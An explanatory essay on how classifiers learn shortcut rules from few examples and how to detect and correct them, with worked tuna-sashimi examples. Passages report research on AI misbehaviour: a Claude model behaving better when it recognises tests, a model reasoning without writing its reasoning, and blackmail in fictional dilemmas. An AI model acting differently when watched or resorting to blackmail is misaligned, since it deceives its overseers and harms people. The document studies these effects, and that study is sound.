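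These numbers also call for some caution. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from damage to the model. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8, whose internal design is unusual. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Still, the models clearly don't all learn the same thing from the same examples.

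### Do the same problems arise with ten examples?

Most of these experiments used thousands of examples, so their results don't apply directly to a teacher who has ten or twenty. Biased collection should be at least as serious a problem for her. Suppose that in 95% of cases, good tuna is served on slate and bad tuna on something else. A collection of 10,000 pictures then contains about 500 exceptions, which a learner could use to discover that the plate isn't the rule. Ten random pictures have a 60% chance of containing no exceptions. If the teacher collects all ten in one restaurant, there may be no exceptions there at all.

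Faint cues are less of a threat when there are few examples. Networks needed many retinal photographs to learn to predict sex, and a classifier trained on ten X-rays is unlikely to pick up a slight difference in sharpness between two hospitals unless its frozen embedding already makes that difference prominent. Cues that pretraining has made prominent, such as backgrounds, textures and the general style of a picture, are a greater concern. These cues may differ between two encoders with the same accuracy.

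The results on language models are the hardest to apply to learning from a few examples. Fine-tuning on 6,000 answers changes a model's weights, but examples in a prompt don't, so the experiments by Betley and colleagues don't show that ten bad examples in a prompt would have similar effects. The cheese experiment is more relevant because its lesson doesn't depend on the number of examples. Another thousand conversations in which the assistant chose cream cheese over Brie would fit affordability and patriotism equally well, while a single choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one would distinguish the two.

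## How can one find out which rule was learned, and correct it?

To find out whether a tuna classifier relies on the plate, one can photograph the same piece of sashimi on slate and on a paper plate, then compare the classifier's answers. If they differ, the plate affects the classification, regardless of how the network works internally. Steging and colleagues apply the same principle in test sets that isolate one legal condition at a time.

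It helps to record the score as well as the verdict. In the earlier example, the embedding has two numbers, 3 or −3 for the plate and 1 or −1 for the fish, and the classifier has learned weights of 3 and 1. Good fish on slate scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. On a paper plate it scores −8, and the verdict changes to no. Bad fish on slate scores 8, so the verdict is still yes. The fish has a small effect on the score, but the plate outweighs it, so someone who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the classifier ignores the fish.

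This method can miss a cue that has a substitute. If a classifier gives a positive label to any picture with slate or chopsticks, removing just one of them from a picture that has both doesn't change the label. The tester has to remove both, and ten suspected cues can be removed in 1,023 different combinations. Editing a photograph can also change more than the plate, for example by leaving a hard edge around the fish. Replacing the slate with another piece of slate is a useful control, because any change in the score must then come from the editing.

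The larger limitation is that people test only the cues they suspect. Few would have thought of eye make-up as a sign of low haemoglobin before an image generator revealed the link.

### Heat maps

A heat map seems to avoid this limitation because nobody has to name a cue in advance. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

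As with the blood vessels of the retina, the map shows only where the relevant property is, so somebody still has to take measurements to find out what it is.

A map can also leave out a cue that matters. Suppose slate and chopsticks each add 1 to a score that can't rise above 1. In a picture with both, slightly changing either one leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank in both places. A map can also make the opposite error and mostly trace the outlines in the photograph. To check for this, one can replace the network's weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If the two maps look alike, they reveal little about what the network learned.

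Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) note in *Concepts from Representations* that such maps are not guaranteed to reflect how the network reached its answer. The maps are still an easy way to get guesses for someone who plans to test those guesses in another way.

### Reading the embedding

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as the kind of plate, from the embedding. Someone labels a set of pictures by plate, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest, which is essential because a probe can fit a small set of labels by chance. A high score on the test shows that the embedding contains the attribute, but not that the classifier uses it, just as the X-ray networks encoded patients' ages without necessarily using them.

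To test whether a model uses an attribute, one can remove the attribute and see what the model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such a test on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal numbers that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may be higher. But changing a model's internal numbers can also make it misbehave for other reasons, so subtracting random directions of the same size provides a useful comparison.

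One can also read the reasoning that language models write before they answer. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. This has made Anthropic's interpretability team more interested in tools for examining a model's internals. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts represented in a model's inner layers without anyone first choosing an attribute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states, fits a separate readout to each group and mostly discards groups with poor readouts. The improved version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although they present the result as preliminary.

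### Forcing the answer through named concepts

One can build a classifier whose predictions are based on readable attributes, instead of examining a finished one. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a list of named attributes, such as "raw fish" or "rectangular plate", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A user can see which attributes led to a prediction and change a score that looks wrong.

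Gong and colleagues build the list from recurring patterns that a program finds in the embeddings of CLIP, a pretrained network. For each pattern, a vision-language model describes the pictures that show it most strongly, and a language model summarises the descriptions in a phrase. The system uses a language model's scores to remove phrases that describe backgrounds or things nobody could see, then keeps the phrases that together best reconstruct the embeddings. It expresses each new picture as a weighted sum of a few phrases, discards whatever the sum doesn't capture, and applies a linear classifier.

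Across eleven datasets, this classifier was 86.97% accurate, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear probe on the same network. It did relatively poorly on skin tumours (81.39% against 83.18%), probably because a general model lacks the vocabulary to describe them. With one to sixteen labelled images per class, it beat an earlier bottleneck classifier by about five percentage points on average. The earlier classifier's attributes came from a language model that was not given the images.

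The small loss of accuracy is only partly reassuring. One of the phrases the system weighted most heavily in recognising a bassoon was "a long-handled tool". A weighted sum of enough phrases can reconstruct most of an embedding, so the weights may carry information that has little to do with what the phrases mean, which researchers call leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the attribute labels among the training pictures, so that "has wings" may be attached to a picture of a lorry. A model that relies on the meaning of its attributes should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes. The paper's proposed system passed, but an older design leaked strongly because its final stage could infer the class from the exact values of the attribute scores.

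Leakage can also take the form of a misleading name. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a system that uses named facial features to judge whether sheep are in pain. Eleven noses were visible in twelve test pictures, and the system labelled six of them "extended V" when annotators had labelled them "shallow U". It judged all six sheep free of pain, and the label pushed the score in that direction. The system had evidently found some sign of a pain-free sheep other than the one named in the label. Severe cases are rare in such collections, so it had few examples to learn what some of the labels meant. A teacher with ten photographs would have the same difficulty with most of the attributes on a list.

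Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the list with ordinary sentences. A vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, usually five. A program replaces the name of the class, and of any broader category, with a phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then learns to predict the label from the captions without receiving the picture. To see which phrases matter, the researchers delete one at a time and measure how far the score for the correct class falls. They use a heat map over the words only to suggest which phrases to delete.

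This approach is hard to apply to food because an ingredient's name is often the only short way to describe it. Without the words "tuna" and "sashimi", a caption might read "thin red slices of the object on a black plate". That would fit beef carpaccio equally well, and the plate is now one of the more informative details. Lists of attributes have a related problem. Gong and colleagues point out that language models tend to suggest attributes such as taste, which no photograph shows.

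Captions may still leak the label in Cagliyan and colleagues' design, which they describe as free of leakage by construction because the classifier receives only text. The model that writes the captions is given the picture. If it recognises sashimi, it may describe what sashimi usually looks like instead of what is on this plate, and deleting the name won't remove that description.

### Letting a language model write the rule

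A written rule can also start from labelled cases. In *It's 2025*, Baker (2025) calls his version Narrative Learning. One language model, the overseer, writes instructions for sorting cases into two classes, and a cheaper model applies them to each case separately. The overseer then receives the scores, with a few cases the cheaper model got right and a few it got wrong, and rewrites the instructions. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on a separate set of cases. The final classifier takes a majority vote among three sets of instructions, and Baker tests it on held-out data.

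Language models already know a good deal about well-known datasets, so Baker disguised them. The passengers of the Titanic became medical patients and breast tumours became exoplanets, with new names and scales for all the measurements. Translated back, one set of instructions for the Titanic says that a passenger died if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise survived:

- The passenger had at least four siblings or spouses aboard.
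- He was male, boarded at Southampton and was at least 3.33 years old.
- She was female, boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7 for her ticket.

The rule makes the odd prediction that nearly every man who boarded at Cherbourg survived. A reader can spot this at once and check it against the records. To find the same flaw in a neural network, someone would have to think of testing how the port of boarding affects its predictions.

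The readable rules are better evidence for the method than its accuracy comparison with conventional methods, which is harder to interpret. In Baker's tables, the written rules scored 78.4% on the Titanic data, against 76.5% for the best conventional method, and 89.4% on breast tumours, against 85.2%. On credit records they scored 68.1%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. But the conventional methods look suspiciously weak. Logistic regression scored only 68.3% on an invented dataset with no noise and a straight boundary between the classes, which should be easy for a linear method. For another dataset, Baker reports perfect accuracy in the text but 75% in the table.

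Showing the overseer ten cases of each kind instead of three made no detectable difference, which is encouraging for people with few examples. One could also use the procedure to describe an existing classifier by replacing people's labels with the classifier's. One would then need to test the written rule on unusual cases, such as sashimi on a paper plate.

### One good example against ten random ones

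Once somebody suspects that the learned rule depends on the plate rather than the fish, the simplest correction is an example that the two rules would label differently. In the earlier table of seven possible rules about tuna, sesame seeds and a black plate, one picture of a tuna sandwich on a black plate, labelled "no", ruled out three.

Ten random pictures from the web would rule out far fewer rules. If each of the three attributes appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten shows a black plate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. On average, the ten pictures rule out about 0.3 of the seven rules. The teacher would need about 300 random pictures for a 95% chance of ruling out "black plate" alone.

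How much the chosen picture helps also depends on the learner. In the two-number embedding, good fish on slate is at (3, 1) and bad fish on other plates is at (−3, −1). The teacher has ten pictures of each and adds one picture of bad fish on slate, at (3, −1), labelled "no". Suppose the learner is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. It now has to separate (3, 1) from (3, −1), which differ only in the second number, so the boundary becomes the line where that number is 0 and the weight on the plate drops to zero. The classifier will then accept good fish on a paper plate, at (−3, 1), although the examples include none.

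The extra picture hardly changes a classifier that compares class averages. It moves the "no" average from (−3, −1) to (−2.45, −1). Good fish on a paper plate is still much closer to that (a squared distance of 4.3) than to the "yes" average (36), so the classifier rejects it. The teacher would have to balance the plates in both groups, which would put the averages at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A prototype method therefore needs contrasting examples in matching numbers, not just one.

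### Training rivals and asking about their disagreements

A teacher who doesn't suspect the plate can let a program look for the ambiguity. Diverse-hypothesis methods train two or more classifiers on the same labelled pictures and also use a pool of unlabelled ones. Training reduces

error on the labelled pictures + λ × agreement on the unlabelled pictures,

where λ sets how strongly the second term counts. The classifiers must all fit the labels, but they get a better total if they differ elsewhere. One might come to rely on the plate and another on the fish. The program then shows a person the pictures on which they disagree most, and her answers show which classifier to keep.

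Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tested a similar approach on the tank story. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on a new, unlabelled collection in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their program then found a second classifier that explained the original labels in a different way. A person could tell which classifier had learned about tanks by looking at the two pictures on which they disagreed most, and the new classifier sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

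Leask and colleagues wrote up this demonstration for their company's website and don't explain how the program works or give accuracy figures. The demonstration also depended on a suitable pool of unlabelled pictures. If every forest in that pool had been dark too, the two classifiers would have labelled every picture the same way. And if the fish is hard to detect in the embedding, the second classifier may learn a different shortcut, such as the chopsticks, and the person's answers would then pick the better of two wrong rules.

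Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, apply the idea after training, when a classifier is used on new kinds of picture that nobody can label. The usual remedy is to adjust the network until its answers on the new pictures become more confident. They ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. Measured confidence was almost the same each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

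They therefore keep several adjusted copies of the network, push them to respond differently to the pictures, and average their answers. In their tests, this improved on existing methods by 1 to 4%. When pictures arrived one at a time, averaging alone improved one network by 2.23%, so averaging may account for much of the benefit. The method saves time because no person takes part, but it leaves the ambiguity unresolved, since the average will rely on the plate if most of the copies do.

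### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, and the plate may be all it needs for that. A generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of a picture given its label, and so has to account for the plate, the fish and everything else. To classify a new picture x, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(label | x) ∝ P(x | label) × P(label)

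Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build generative classifiers from image generators. They add random noise to a picture and use the generator to predict that noise, given each possible class in turn. They repeat this many times and choose the class with the smallest prediction error. For text, they use a language model and choose the label that makes the words most probable.

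They compared this with ordinary training on five standard datasets with known misleading cues. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The "hard cases" are the group on which the classifier does worst or, for Camelyon, images from a new hospital. Each cell gives the ordinary classifier's accuracy, then the generative one's.

| Dataset | Task | Usual test cases | Hard cases |
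|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water bird | 88.8% → 96.8% | 32.2% → 79.4% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 92.4% → 91.2% | 50.5% → 69.4% |
| Camelyon | tissue slides | 95.2% → 98.3% | 78.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW | satellite images | 51.1% → 62.8% | 27.5% → 35.8% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | 90.6% → 79.8% | 53.3% → 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on the hard cases every time, though by varying margins, and its training didn't specify which cue to avoid. On CelebA, it scored 69.4% on the hard cases, and an ordinary classifier trained on rebalanced classes did almost as well, at 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained eight points on the hard comments but lost nearly eleven on the usual ones.

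The image generators were also much larger than the networks they competed with. Li and colleagues checked whether size explained the results by trying larger ordinary networks, which did not help, and by matching the sizes exactly on CivilComments. They also trained a model on CivilComments to predict the words first and the label last. It scored 35.4% on the hard comments, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. The model therefore has to learn what the text looks like for each label, not just how to model text.

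A calculation shows why this can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the plate matches the label 90% of the time, while the fish's number is always close to 1 for yes and −1 for no, with a standard deviation of 0.15. In this case, linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest generative methods, divides the difference between the two class averages by the variance within each class.

| Cue | Difference between averages | Variance within a class | Weight |
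|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 4.8 | 3.24 | 1.5 |
| fish | 2 | 0.0225 | 89 |

The plate's number differs more between the classes, but it also varies much more within each one, so the classifier gives it very little weight. Good fish on a paper plate scores about 89 − 3 × 1.5 = 84, and the classifier accepts it. If the fish's number is less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6 and the classifier rejects about 37% of the good fish on paper plates. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 1,026 features. When the intended feature was consistent, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands of examples to do the same. The generative method did worse than logistic regression when the intended feature was noisier.

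The method can't help if the shortcut has no exceptions among the labelled pictures. The plate's variance is then zero, so the same formula would give it unlimited weight. Even if the shortcut holds for 90% of pictures, a random sample of 16 will contain no exceptions 19% of the time. The image generators are also slow because they process each picture many times for every class, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractical at present. They trained the networks from scratch on whole datasets, so their results don't show how well the approach would work with ten photographs and a pretrained encoder.

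### Giving reasons with the examples

All of these corrections leave the learner to work out why each label is right. Kutasov and colleagues gave the reasons more directly, by training Claude on transcripts in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons. After training on about 85 million tokens (pieces of words) of these transcripts, Claude's rate of harmful behaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about 1%.

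These transcripts closely resembled the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also tried training data that did not. In this set, a user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help with a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as the earlier 85 million tokens had. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

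The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on cases like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on cases like the test.

Advice on ethical dilemmas is not enough by itself, because its quality matters a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left this step out, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19%.

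In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and were not about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The researchers are unsure which feature of the stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

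The evidence that reasons carry over further than examples is good but not conclusive, because the advice data differed from the test-like data in subject and preparation as well as in reasons. In December 2026, seven months after this work, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is therefore better treated as one success than as a reliable method.

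Targeted training can also have effects beyond the cases it targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. This may be because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and a shortcut that works on one is less likely to work on all of them.

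### What each method requires

The choice between these methods often depends on what the teacher already has.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Extra data | A person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature | which features to suspect | matched pairs of pictures | making the pairs |
| Heat map | none | none | interpreting the maps |
| Probe | which attribute to look for | pictures labelled for it | labelling them |
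| Named concepts | none, if a model proposes the names | pictures to build the list from | checking that the names fit |
| Written rule | none | labelled cases for testing | reading the rule |
| Contrasting examples | which rules are in competition | a few chosen pictures | finding or making them |
| Rival classifiers | none | unlabelled pictures that separate the cues | judging the disagreements |
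| Generative classifier | none | labelled pictures, including exceptions | little, but much computing |
| Reasons | why each answer is right | none | writing or checking the reasons |

Someone with twenty labelled photographs of tuna and a folder of unlabelled ones could start by comparing rival classifiers, because this requires no theory about what has gone wrong. Two linear probes on different pretrained encoders take seconds to train and may well rely on different cues. The person can then label the photographs on which the probes disagree. If most of those show good fish on odd plates, at least one probe may be using the plate as a cue, which the person can test by photographing the same fish on two plates.
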